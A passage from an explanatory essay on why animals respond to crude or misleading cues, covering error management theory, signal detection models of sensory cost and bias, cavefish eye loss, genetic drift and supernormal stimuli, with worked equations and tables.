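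Nearly all of this research concerns young adults. Obrecht and Agrillo reviewed 83 studies and found that the participants' average age was 22.9. They found no attempt to replicate the bias specifically in people over 40. They also cite work in which men in long-term relationships tended to underestimate their partners' interest.

### Biased action without biased belief

Even if men clearly approached too many uninterested women, that would not show that they overestimated their chances. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) illustrates this with the actor George Clooney. In the example, 2 percent of women would welcome his advances, and he knows it. Missing an opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that a 1 percent chance of success is enough. He therefore approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98 percent of the time, so nearly all his errors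 go one way even though his beliefs are accurate.

For McKay and Efferson, a belief shows an interesting bias only if it departs systematically from that of a Bayesian, someone who correctly updates probabilities on the available evidence. Let $z$ be the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the other. A Bayesian who always takes the option with the better average payoff will act to avoid the worse error whenever the probability of the situation in which it can occur satisfies

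$$p > \frac{1}{1+z}$$

The required probability is 50 percent when the costs are equal, 25 percent when $z$ is 3, 9 percent when it is 10 and 1 percent when it is 99. Most of the fall happens at low values of $z$, so fairly modest differences in cost can produce very lopsided behaviour. The full model allows for noisy choices, which raises the required probability but doesn't change the curve's general shape.

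Many different beliefs could therefore lie behind the same behaviour. A man might approach more women because he thinks success is more likely, because he thinks a missed chance matters more, or because he is more confident that he is in a setting where a slap does little harm. He could even underestimate his chances if he overestimated the value of success enough to make up for it.

Unequal costs also do not explain why a false belief would evolve. A man convinced that every woman wants him will miss no opportunities, but he will waste effort that a better-informed man would save. Likewise, a listener would do best to judge correctly when an approaching object will arrive and get ready a little early. A biased estimate helps only if something rules out an accurate one. If listeners are bound to misjudge the time, for example, they do better to guess too early than too late. McKay and Efferson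 argue that Haselton and Nettle needed this assumption but left it out. Without it, error management theory reduces to expected utility theory, the standard account of choosing the option with the best average payoff.

The argument does not require conscious belief. Two mammals might each lose 100 times as much from missing a predator as from fleeing needlessly. One estimates the chance of a predator accurately and flees when it exceeds 1 in 101. The other overestimates the odds a hundredfold and flees when a predator seems more likely than not. Both flee from the same rustles. At the mouth of a burrow, the two errors might be equally harmful. If the first mammal adjusts to this change, it will flee only when a predator is more likely than not. The second will still flee when the true chance exceeds 1 in 101, because it still overestimates the odds.

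An experiment on belief therefore has to make accurate and biased beliefs lead to different choices. Wilke and Barrett asked people to predict whether the next item in a sequence would be a hit, such as a piece of fruit, or a miss. Participants predicted streaks although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. Both kinds of error cost them the same, so unequal costs did not complicate the result. But every strategy does equally well against a random sequence, so betting on streaks lost them nothing and may not have reflected a belief in streaks. McKay and Efferson suggest using sequences in which hits tend to follow misses. Someone who learned the pattern would then bet against streaks, and someone who kept expecting streaks would lose money.

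They accept that the courtship studies come closer to showing a biased belief, because men and women who watch the same woman give different ratings. But the two sexes may have had different experiences and drawn reasonable conclusions from them.

### What might prevent accurate beliefs

Johnson, Haselton and colleagues accept that people can combine accurate estimates with cautious action, as when they look before crossing a road, but argue that the limits of brains and evolution often prevent this. People rarely have good statistics on how likely or harmful their errors are, and processing them would be demanding. A biased estimate may also take less effort or time to produce, or be easier to evolve from existing machinery. Finally, a better design may require a series of small changes that would each lower fitness, in which case selection would not reach it.

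All of these constraints are plausible, and together they supply the kind of assumption that McKay and Efferson asked for. But the argument lacks a measurement, for any particular bias, of how much more time or resources an accurate estimate would have taken. Johnson and colleagues also cite Kahneman and Tversky's view that people are not Bayesian at all. That view implies that people's beliefs are often wrong, but not that they err in the less harmful direction. Johnson and Fowler's model of overconfidence is more relevant. In it, contestants who overrate themselves decide as well as fully informed ones who add a suitable allowance for risk, and they need much less information.

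*Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* (Fox, 2024) proposes instead that people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they demand, and learn the particular biases from experience and culture. Fox exempts biases of perception, such as the one Neuhoff found. The evidence includes studies in which women past menopause, and women especially interested in a committed relationship, did not underestimate men's commitment. Learning would explain this, but so would an inherited bias that fades when pregnancy is no longer possible. Either way, the bias seems to depend on a woman's present circumstances, so the past consequences of each error cannot alone have fixed it. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) considers the further possibility that people pick up unjustified beliefs and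 harmful choices by observing how often others make each choice.

### How much of a crude cue this explains

When one error is more harmful than the other, the number of false alarms that results depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. The table shows the mammal from the previous section, whose critical ratio was 0.19, with progressively better hearing. Each row uses the best threshold for that level of hearing.

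| d′ | Predators escaped | Harmless rustles that cause flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 97% | 43% |
| 3 | 98% | 17% |
| 4 | 99% | 6% |

Sharper hearing doesn't change how much harm each error does, but with sharp enough hearing, the mammal escapes just as many predators while ignoring nearly all the wind. Unequal harms therefore produce many false alarms only when the mammal has trouble telling predators from wind, and they don't explain why it has that trouble.

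This limits how well the theory can explain responses to dummies. Suppose a gull can see that an object's shape is 10,000 times as likely in a stone as in an egg, and that it meets stray eggs and stones equally often. Even if losing an egg is 100 times as harmful as retrieving a stone, the gull should leave the object alone. Retrieving it would be justified only if losing an egg were more than 10,000 times as harmful, which would require retrieving a stone to do almost no harm.

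The fact that one error is more harmful than the other also doesn't explain why a gull prefers a large speckled dummy to its own egg. A gull that retrieves the dummy and leaves the egg makes the more harmful error.

### How to show that unequal costs are the cause

Besides estimating the losses in advance, researchers should check that the evidence is ambiguous to the animal. They can test this by rewarding it for telling the target from the dummy. If it soon learns to do so, its senses were good enough all along, and researchers also have to explain why its ordinary response didn't use them.

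The next step is to change the payoffs while leaving the cues alone, as in the ferret experiment, and check that the threshold moves but d′ does not. If the other error becomes the worse one, the bias should reverse. This test would only show that an animal responds to present payoffs, whereas in error management theory the bias also reflects losses its ancestors faced. To test for that, researchers could take two populations whose ancestors faced different losses and raise animals from both under identical conditions. A difference in threshold that matched those losses would be good evidence, provided that the two populations could discriminate equally well.

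An informative first experiment would be to offer a male jewel beetle a female and a bottle side by side. If he chose at random, he may be unable to tell them apart, and the large reproductive loss from missing a female could explain why he mounts both. If he reliably chose the bottle, that loss could not be the reason.

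## What finer discrimination costs and when it pays

Sharper hearing would spare the mammal in the rustle example most of its needless flights. The usual explanation for why it doesn't evolve is that better eyes, ears and brains use energy and time that could have gone into growth and breeding. This holds only if a sharper sense lowers fitness more than the avoided errors raise it. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) presents a model that compares the two effects. Ordinary signal detection theory treats d′ as fixed and optimizes only the threshold. In this model d′ evolves too, and each unit of it lowers fitness by a fixed amount, $k$.

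### Finding the best combination

Turner and colleagues work in units of fitness, but the algebra is shorter if we count losses. Let $A$ be the harm of a false alarm multiplied by the frequency of non-targets, and $B$ the harm of a miss multiplied by the frequency of targets. For the rustles, $A$ is 1 × 0.95, or 0.95, and $B$ is 100 × 0.05, or 5. If harmless rustles centre on 0 and predators on d′, a mammal with its cut-off at $t$ has an expected loss per rustle of

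$$L = A\,[1-\Phi(t)] + B\,\Phi(t-d') + k\,d'$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. The first term is the loss from false alarms and the second is the loss from misses. The third is the upkeep of the senses, which the animal pays whatever it decides.

At the minimum, a tiny change in $t$ or d′ makes no difference to the loss. Write $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for the height of the normal curve at $z$. Raising the cut-off slightly reduces the loss from false alarms at a rate of $A\varphi(t)$ and increases the loss from misses at a rate of $B\varphi(d'-t)$, so these two rates must be equal. Raising d′ slightly reduces the loss from misses at that same rate and adds $k$. Therefore

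$$A\,\varphi(t) = B\,\varphi(d'-t) = k$$

Taking logarithms gives the distance from the cut-off to each average:

$$t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{A}{k\sqrt{2\pi}}} \qquad\qquad d'-t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{B}{k\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

The best d′ is the sum of the two:

$$d' = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{A}{k\sqrt{2\pi}}} + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{B}{k\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

With $k$ at 0.2, this comes to 1.13 + 2.14, or about 3.3. Because the formula takes the square root of a logarithm, the best d′ changes slowly. If hearing took a tenth of the resources, it would rise only to about 5.5.

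The normal curve is never higher than about 0.4, so $A\varphi(t) = k$ has no solution once $A$ falls below about 2.5$k$. No amount of discrimination then pays, and the mammal should flee from everything. This limit depends on $A$ and not on how deadly the predators are, because an animal that always flees has no misses left to prevent. Better hearing can only spare it needless flights. (If ignoring everything were the better blanket rule, $B$ would set the limit instead.)

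Discrimination can stop being worthwhile well before that limit. For the rustles, the formula has a solution as long as $k$ is below 0.38, but once $k$ exceeds about 0.23, the mammal loses less by always fleeing than it would with the hearing given by that solution.

### Why a poor sensor can be worse than none

The table shows the mammal's expected loss per rustle when it uses the best cut-off for each level of hearing.

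| d′ | Loss from errors alone | Total loss when each unit of d′ costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always flee) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

At the best d′ of 3.3, the total loss is just under 0.86, about a tenth less than if the mammal always fled. The mammal then misses 1.6 percent of predators and flees from 13 percent of harmless rustles. Because harmless rustles are so common, about seven in ten of its flights are still needless. Sharper hearing would leave it worse off, even though its senses might seem crude to an observer.

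The first unit of d′ saves only 0.04, the second 0.33, the third 0.32, the fourth 0.17 and the fifth 0.07. Returns therefore increase up to a d′ of about 1.8 and diminish beyond it. They increase at first because a mammal with very poor hearing should set its cut-off so low that it flees from nearly everything. What it hears then rarely changes what it does, even though its ears still use energy.

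This produces a fitness valley between having no sensor and having a good one. With $k$ at 0.2, fitness is lowest at a d′ of about 1. Below that point, selection favours slightly poorer hearing until the sense disappears. Above it, selection favours slightly sharper hearing, but a mutant that drops the sense and always flees still does better than its neighbours until they reach a d′ of about 2.2. A lineage that starts with a poor sensor may therefore never reach a d′ of 3.3, even though its members would be better off there. Lowering $k$ narrows the valley but doesn't remove it unless $A$ and $B$ are equal.

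The new sensor also needs a suitable threshold. Even if a d′ of 1 required no extra resources, a mammal with its cut-off at the midpoint would lose nearly twice as much as one that always fled. Turner and colleagues reach the same conclusion by mapping which mutants can invade a population that ignores cues. Mutants with poor sensors can invade, but few thresholds allow this when one type of error does much more harm than the other.

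### Ways across the valley

Selection can favor a sensor that would not be worth building from scratch if part of it already exists for another reason. Turner and colleagues use the example of the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which swims away fast when something touches it. Its touch receptors apparently evolved from cellular processes that already responded to pressure. If most of the sensor had already evolved for an earlier use, the benefit of escaping needed to justify only the remaining changes.

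Another way is for the sense to evolve while the two errors do similar harm. Suppose that missing a predator used to do the mammal 19 units of harm instead of 100, so that $A$ and $B$ were both 0.95. There would be no valley, because even a slight improvement in hearing would bring a net benefit, and d′ would climb to about 2.3. If predators then became deadlier and a miss did 100 units of harm, a mammal with that hearing would lose 0.94 per rustle, slightly less than one that always fled. Selection could then raise d′ to 3.3. A mammal whose d′ had reached only 1.5 when the predators changed would lose 1.07, and mutants that always fled would replace it. Both figures apply only if the mammal lowers its threshold as soon as the danger increases. If it kept the old threshold, always fleeing would be better in either case.

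Turner and colleagues conclude that the same environmental change can lead one lineage to develop its senses further and another to lose them. So when an animal lacks a discrimination that would clearly benefit it, we can't infer that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefit once the discrimination worked well. The intermediate stages may have been the obstacle. An individual with much sharper senses should do worse than its neighbours if crude senses are a good trade-off, but better if the intermediate stages were the obstacle.

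### Sharp senses with a strong bias

Turner and colleagues found in their model that a very harmful error can favour both keen senses and a bias, so a biased response does not imply poor senses. They give the example of African savanna herbivores, which have keen senses but are still quick to prepare for flight, depending on how vulnerable the species is. Their other example is mosquitoes that specialise in biting people, which detect human odour reliably and have a strong tendency to attack when they smell it. The model fits both examples, but neither was a test of it.

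This follows from the two distances in the formula. If the loss from missing a predator is 200 units instead of 100, $B$ doubles and $A$ stays the same. The best d′ rises from 3.3 to 3.6, and the best cut-off moves from 0.5 below the midpoint to nearly 0.7 below it, so by that measure the mammal has become more biased. But its cut-off is still 1.13 above the average harmless rustle, because that distance depends only on $A$ and $k$. The mammal therefore still flees from 13 percent of harmless rustles, and its sharper hearing only reduces how many predators it misses.

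This continues only until a miss does about 350 units of harm. Beyond that, the mammal does better to stop discriminating and always flee. Very dangerous predators can therefore favour either better senses or no discrimination. To find out which, researchers should estimate the harm from both errors and the resources the sense requires.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers one task, although most senses serve several. An eye that helps an animal avoid predators also helps it find food, so the eye's total upkeep can't be attributed to either ability alone. Tasks can also conflict. For example, forward-facing eyes may give an animal a sharper view of food but a narrower view of its surroundings, making it more likely to miss predators. Turner and colleagues let the payoffs represent totals over many tasks, but this doesn't capture such conflicts.

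These models also assume that the animal doesn't learn, pause to gather more information, or change its behaviour when tired or hungry. They assume that the cue doesn't evolve, so they don't apply directly to a parasite under selection to resemble its host. They also assume fixed payoffs. Biegler and Brandtzæg (2024) showed that when payoffs change during a single decision, the best bias can be the opposite of the one standard theory gives.

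The assumption that each unit of d′ adds a fixed amount to the loss is also a simplification. If an animal improves its hearing by averaging the signals from more receptors, and each receptor has its own independent noise, d′ grows only with the square root of their number, so doubling d′ takes four times as many receptors. Suppose instead that better hearing adds 0.05 times the square of d′ to the loss. The mammal's total loss is then 0.96 at a d′ of 1, 0.78 at 2, 0.71 at 3 and 0.89 at 4. The minimum is much shallower, and the best d′ is close to 3. The general pattern still holds, but the exact optimum depends on how the added loss grows with d′, which somebody would have to measure.

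### The upkeep of eyes

Turner and colleagues cite a figure of 8 percent for the share of a blowfly's energy used by its retina. BioNumbers' *Fraction of resting ATP consumption used by the retina alone* gives 10 percent of the fly's resting use of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells. Researchers can estimate such figures from the voltage and electrical conductance of the cell membrane, which indicate how many charged particles the cell must pump back across it. Either percentage is large for one sheet of tissue, but it covers everything the fly does with its eyes. We would need to know how much more energy it takes to see slightly better to estimate $k$.

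*Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* comes closer to that. Researchers showed four fly species the same stimuli while recording from inside their light-sensitive cells. They measured how much information each cell transmitted per second and estimated how much energy it used. Both rose with the brightness of the light. Even in darkness, a cell used energy at about 20 percent of its maximum rate to remain ready, so each bit took less energy as the cell transmitted more. This supports treating part of the energy demand as independent of the animal's decisions, as does *Energy limitation as a selective pressure*, a review which notes that neural tissue uses a lot of energy at rest as well as at work. However, the fly study measured bits per second rather than d′, and a fly could transmit more information about flickering light without getting any better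 at telling a mate from a decoy.

The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, has river populations that can see and cave populations that have lost their eyes. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that vision takes 15 percent of the resting metabolism of a one-gram fish and 5 percent of that of an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. As Milius describes, the team removed brains and eyes from both forms, kept the organs alive by flushing them with artificial blood, and compared how much oxygen they used. One strength of this method is that it measures the tissue directly. William Jeffery, a biologist who studies the same fish, told Milius that he would have expected a larger difference if energy were a main cause of the loss.

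A high energy bill doesn't prove that selection removed the eyes to save energy. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, review two other explanations. One is that genes which reduce the eyes also improve something useful. Increased activity of a gene called *sonic hedgehog*, for example, gives the fish more taste buds but makes the eyes degenerate. The other is that harmful mutations in eye genes simply accumulated once sight had no use. Culver and colleagues give the chance that such a mutation has spread through an isolated cave population as

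$$P = 1 - (4N\upsilon + 1)\,e^{-\upsilon t}$$

where $N$ is the effective population size, $\upsilon$ the mutation rate per generation and $t$ the number of generations. With their values of 200 for $N$ and one in 100,000 for $\upsilon$, and the 161,000 to 191,000 generations that one genetic analysis suggests, the chance is about 80 to 85 percent for each gene. Eyes could therefore have disappeared without any saving of energy.

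But the caves are not all isolated, and sighted fish that swim in from outside bring genes for working eyes. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* and estimated that blindness would need a selection coefficient of at least 0.005, and perhaps as much as 0.5, to spread. At the lower figure, a fish with two copies of the blindness gene is 0.5% fitter than a fish with none. The estimate doesn't separate the benefit of saving energy from other sources of selection. Culver and colleagues also point out that few studies have checked whether food is scarce in these caves, and that an experienced early observer doubted it.

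*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that blind cave *Eigenmannia* produce, on average, stronger electric fields than their surface relatives, although making such fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. The paper infers that food is plentiful and that energy saving probably did not drive the loss of the eyes. That inference is weak because electric sensing works in the dark and eyes do not. A fish could therefore benefit from spending a lot of energy on electric sensing and none on eyes.

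Even if energy saving did explain the tetra's blindness, it would do little to explain why a sighted animal stops at a crude cue. Eyes of any size give a d′ of zero in complete darkness, so sight lost its benefit in the cave. A gull that accepts wooden eggs already has working eyes and would only need to use them better.

### The price of learning and of larger brains

Breeding experiments can measure how much improving an ability reduces survival or reproduction, rather than how much energy the ability uses. Researchers select animals for one ability over several generations, then check what else has changed. Fruit flies bred for better learning, for example, produced larvae that competed less well for food.

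The reverse experiment gives a similar result. According to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), fruit flies that had adapted to poor food learned less well. In *Learning Ability and Longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) tested long-lived flies on a standard odour-learning task. Early in life, these flies' learning ability was almost 40 percent lower, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appears in both directions, the first result is less likely to have been an accident of breeding. But odour learning is a broad ability, and a fly that learns better may not be better at telling similar odours apart.

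Fast learning had a much smaller disadvantage in a parasitic wasp. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps from lines selected for fast learning with wasps from unselected lines. The two did not differ in lifespan, body fat, leg length, number of eggs or fecundity. The only sign of a disadvantage was that learning ability declined when selection stopped, and declined less when selection merely weakened. This suggests that fast learners left slightly fewer descendants for some reason that the other measurements missed. Laboratory conditions may also have hidden a disadvantage, since a wasp with plenty of food can support a more demanding brain. This is plausible because poor food mattered in the fruit-fly results.

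The best-known experiment on brain size used guppies descended from wild fish in Trinidad. Researchers set up three separate breeding stocks and, within each, bred one line for larger brains and another for smaller brains. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 percent in brain size relative to body length and by 11.9 percent in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, a plausible drawback of having a larger brain.

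The benefits were less consistent. Guppies with larger brains did better in some cognitive tests, but *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found a survival benefit only for females. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found that, among 96 females tested on a task whose correct answer kept switching, those with larger brains did not use different strategies. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of a larger brain, but not those of any particular discrimination. A guppy might need only a few extra connections to tell one kind of egg or predator from another, in which case the drawbacks of a larger brain would greatly overestimate those of the discrimination.

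A better experiment would select directly for discrimination. Researchers could breed birds or insects that are good at telling two chosen stimuli apart, measure d′ in the selected and unselected lines, and compare how many offspring each line raises when both stimuli are absent. Dividing the difference in offspring by the difference in d′ would estimate $k$. The animals would need natural amounts of food, or the researchers might find almost no disadvantage, as in the wasp result.

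### Time spent deciding

An animal can also improve its discrimination by waiting. According to work that Turner and colleagues cite, chickens spend longer investigating an edible caterpillar when several cues suggest that it might be a dangerous snake. This shows that chickens will take time to reduce their uncertainty, but not how much they lose by taking it.

Suppose the mammal in the grass gets a d′ of 1 from one second of listening, and the noise is independent from one second to the next. As with extra receptors, d′ then grows with the square root of the number of seconds, so reaching 2 takes four seconds and reaching 3 takes nine. Four seconds of listening reduce the loss from errors from 0.95 to 0.58, a saving of about 0.09 per second, and no other length of time saves noticeably more per second. So if each second of delay adds more than about 0.09 to the loss on average, the mammal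 should run at once.

Delay is dangerous only when a predator is present, so a loss of 0.09 per second means that, when one is, each second of delay raises the chance of being caught by about two percentage points. The risk could easily rise faster than that if the predator is already within reach, but might not if it is at the far side of a field. The same animal could then reasonably bolt from a nearby rustle without checking it and stop to listen to a distant one, although its hearing is equally good in both cases.

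The assumption of independent noise probably overstates how useful listening is. A single gust can last several seconds, so the mammal may learn little in the fourth second that it had not learned in the first. A gull deciding whether to retrieve an egg is in less of a hurry. If it could recognise a dummy by looking for two more seconds, the lost time would be a poor explanation for its mistake unless the delay put the nest in danger.

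## How common misleading stimuli must be before a finer check pays

A gull benefits from taking a second look at everything that resembles an egg only if some of those objects are not eggs. Apart from the time and energy it spends, the gull also risks rejecting one of its own eggs by mistake. Simple algebra can show how common misleading stimuli must be for the benefit to exceed that risk.

### The break-even frequency

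Take an animal that responds to every object with a certain cue, and a mutant that checks each of these objects again before responding. Let $q$ be the share of cue-bearing objects that are misleading, $H$ the harm of being fooled by one, and $c$ the share of them that the check catches. Let $V$ be the value of a target, $r$ the share of targets that the check wrongly rejects, and $u$ its upkeep per object. The mutant's average gain per object is

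$$G = q\,c\,H - (1-q)\,r\,V - u$$

The check pays when this is above zero, which happens when $q$ exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{rV + u}{cH + rV}$$

Suppose an organism loses 10 units when it is fooled, gains 50 from a target, and uses 0.1 to maintain the check. If the check catches 90 percent of misleading objects and wrongly rejects 1 percent of targets, it breaks even when misleading objects make up 0.6/9.5, or about 6.3 percent, of the objects encountered. The table changes one assumption at a time.

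| Assumption changed | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| No upkeep | 5.3% |
| No targets wrongly rejected | 1.1% |
| 5 percent of targets wrongly rejected | 22.6% |
| A target is worth 5, not 50 | 1.7% |
| Being fooled costs 100, not 10 | 0.7% |

Removing the upkeep makes little difference, because at break-even about four fifths of the loss from a finer check comes from wrongly rejected targets. Researchers who study the energy needs of eyes and brains can therefore miss the check's main drawback.

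The same formula applies to the jewel beetle from the first section, which gained 10 units from each mating and lost 50 on each bottle. Even if a check this accurate needed no upkeep, it would benefit the beetle only if more than about one in 450 of its encounters was with a bottle. Only one in a thousand was, so the beetle did better without the check.

These figures assume that the check is equally strict however rare misleading objects are. If its strictness can evolve too, it should become more lenient as misleading objects become rarer. A check that catches 90 percent of misleading objects and rejects 1 percent of targets has a d′ of about 3.6. When 2 percent of objects are misleading, the best threshold for that d′ catches 61 percent of them and rejects one target in 2,300. The gain then offsets the upkeep of 0.1, so the break-even frequency falls from 6.3 percent to about 2 percent,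 and upkeep becomes the main obstacle to a finer check.

That lower figure depends on a normal curve, whose far tail is so thin that almost no target looks wrong. Real gulls occasionally lay odd-looking eggs, which would raise the break-even frequency.

### When chance outweighs a small advantage

A finer check may fail to spread even when misleading stimuli are common enough to make it beneficial on balance. Each generation inherits a finite sample of its parents' genes, so gene frequencies change at random even when the genes make no difference to survival. Biologists call this *genetic drift*. Futuyma (2004) explains that one of two equally good versions of a gene will eventually replace the other through drift alone.

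Selection has to act before drift makes one version of a gene universal. If a version gives an advantage of $s$, selection needs roughly $1/s$ generations to change its frequency substantially. Drift takes about $N$ generations, where $N$ is the effective population size (the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast, usually smaller than the headcount). An advantage well below $1/N$ therefore makes little difference to which version becomes universal.

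Suppose that 7 percent of cue-bearing objects are misleading, slightly above the break-even point of 6.3 percent. The check then gains 0.065 units per object, or 0.14 percent of the average payoff without it, which is 45.8. If these encounters contribute a hundredth of an animal's total fitness, the advantage shrinks to about 1 in 70,000.

A formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads through the whole population:

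$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

Here $s$ is the advantage from one copy of the gene, and two copies give $2s$. A mutation with no effect has a $1/(2N)$ chance of spreading to the whole population. The table compares the chance the check would have with that figure.

| Effective population size | Mutation that adds the check | Mutation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.03 times as likely to spread | 0.97 times |
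| 10,000 | 1.3 times | 0.74 times |
| 100,000 | 5.7 times | 0.02 times |
| 1,000,000 | 57 times | Practically never |

The last column matters because a check has to persist once it has evolved, and a random mutation is more likely to damage a working mechanism than to build one. In a population of 10,000, damaging mutations would spread almost as easily as neutral ones, and the check would probably decay. Misleading objects would have to make up about 11 percent of the total for the check's advantage to reach one in 10,000.

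The calculation shows roughly where drift is a plausible explanation, though there is no sharp boundary at $1/N$. Drift could well explain why a scarce bird lacks a finer check, but it would less easily explain the same lack in an insect with an effective population of millions.

### Staddon's argument about exaggerated cues

The break-even calculation can explain why a gull tolerates a giant egg, but not why it prefers one. *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) is usually credited with the argument that selection acts against errors only on the side of the target where wrong objects occur. If nearly all the wrong objects near a gull's nest are smaller than eggs, a gull that favors large objects will make fewer mistakes. Favoring them too strongly does it no harm, because it never meets an egg twice the normal size.

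We can see how this works with a simple model. Suppose that a gull's response to an object follows a bell curve around some preferred size. Measure sizes in standard deviations of that curve, and put eggs at 0 and pebbles at −1. Suppose also that responding fully to every pebble would do half as much harm as responding fully to every egg does good. If the gull's preferred size is $m$, its payoff is

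$$W(m) = e^{-m^2/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(m+1)^2/2}$$

This is highest when the preferred size $m$ is about 0.29, which is larger than any egg the gull has met. Compared with a gull that prefers the exact size of an egg, a gull with this preference responds 4 percent less to eggs, but its response to pebbles falls from 61 to 43 percent of the maximum. If equally harmful objects also occurred at +1, the best preferred size would be exactly 0, the size of an egg.

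Selection in this model produces a modest shift. It doesn't directly determine how a gull responds to an egg at 3 or 4, because gulls never meet such eggs. Drift could change that response in either direction, so the absence of selection can't by itself explain why so many animals prefer the exaggerated version. To explain that preference, we need to know how a nervous system extends a response from familiar objects to unfamiliar ones.

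### How nervous systems extend a response

An animal that learns to tell two stimuli apart can show a similar bias within its own lifetime. If it is rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not another, it may respond most strongly to a third stimulus beyond the rewarded one, an effect called *peak shift*. The psychologist Kenneth Spence explained it as a curve of attraction around the rewarded stimulus minus a curve of inhibition around the unrewarded one. With the numbers from the gull model, Spence's subtraction gives the same equation and the same peak at 0.29.

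Spence's explanation also predicts that the shift should vanish when unrewarded stimuli lie on both sides of the rewarded one. *When time matters* (2026) used this arrangement and found no peak shift, and it cites an earlier human experiment by Ng and colleagues with the same result. These findings support the idea that one-sided experience causes the shift. They support Staddon only indirectly, because the subjects learned their responses rather than inheriting them.

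Peak shift can be small when the unrewarded stimuli lie on one side of the rewarded one. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023), bumblebees responded about equally often to a rewarded stimulus and to a new one just beyond it. The paper describes this as weak peak shift, although in a clear shift the bees would have responded more often to the new stimulus. *Peak shift discrimination learning as a mechanism of signal evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) likewise describes the preference as directional but limited. So peak shift might explain a preference for eggs slightly larger than normal, but it less easily explains a preference that keeps growing with egg size.

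Ghirlanda and Enquist (1999), in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, proposed a model in which the response does keep growing. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the products of their activations:

$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

In the overlap model, an animal ranks a new stimulus by its overlap with the positive stimulus minus its overlap with the negative one. Suppose a pebble activates two receptors at 0.4 each, an egg at 0.6 and a giant egg at 0.8. With the egg as the positive stimulus and the pebble as the negative one, the pebble scores 0.16, the egg 0.24 and the giant egg 0.32. The giant egg scores highest because it activates the receptors more strongly, even though it is no more similar to the egg than the pebble is. Spence's subtraction can also favour an object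 larger than the egg, but only because of the pebble. In the overlap model, the giant egg would score higher than the egg even without a negative stimulus, because its overlap with the egg is 0.96 and the egg's overlap with itself is only 0.72. Similarity to the egg alone could not produce that result, because no other object can be more similar to the egg than the egg itself.

The model fits an experiment in which rats learned to respond to noise at either 78 or 87 decibels and received no reward at the other level. The rats responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level toward the rewarded one, whichever was louder. Gulls choosing between grey dummy eggs consistently preferred the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer white. Male grayling butterflies pursued darker dummies more often. In this model, a preference for dark objects requires a lighter negative stimulus,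 but nobody knows what that stimulus would have been for the butterflies' ancestors.

In a later review, *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) found that responses usually peak near the familiar stimulus when the total stimulation stays the same and only its pattern over the receptors changes. When the intensity changes, responses often keep rising. This held for insects, fish, birds and mammals, and for both learned and inherited responses. The image of a larger egg covers more of the retina, so size may behave partly like intensity, whereas a change of hue should not.

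These findings don't contradict Staddon's account, but they make it incomplete. A gull's response could increase with size because of how its receptors work, even if its ancestors had never met a pebble. To stop the increase at giant sizes, the gull would need a further check that sets an upper limit. Giant eggs don't occur in nature, so $q$ for that check is zero, and the check could only make the gull reject some of its own larger eggs. Generalization can explain where the preference comes from, but the break-even calculation can explain why selection doesn't remove it.

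Staddon's argument predicts no consistent preference for exaggeration in animals whose ancestors met no wrong objects on either side of the true target, while the receptor model still predicts a preference for more intense stimuli. Researchers could also breed animals for many generations among harmful objects that are larger than the true target. Both accounts would then predict a preference for smaller targets, but only if selection had enough time and suitable mutations.

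An open-ended preference, however, is not always a mistake. *Endless forms of sexual selection* uses the term for a response that keeps rising as a trait grows, and *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* found such preferences in a small cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells. When 80 fish chose among printed replicas, they preferred shells that were larger, longer or wider at the opening than average. A longer shell lets a fish retreat further from a predator. The laboratory males also averaged 36.5 millimetres long, whereas wild males rarely exceed 30, so a larger shell may have fitted them better. Researchers need to show that an exaggerated object is worse for the animal before they treat the preference as an error.

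### Rare enemies

Unlike the pebbles that gulls retrieve, some misleading stimuli belong to animals that benefit from the mistake. The jellyfish *Olindias formosus* has fluorescent lures on its tentacles. In *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* (2015), young rockfish approached these lures strongly and aggressively. A fish that approaches a lure may die, so selection on the fish to recognize the deception might seem much stronger than selection on the jellyfish to improve it.

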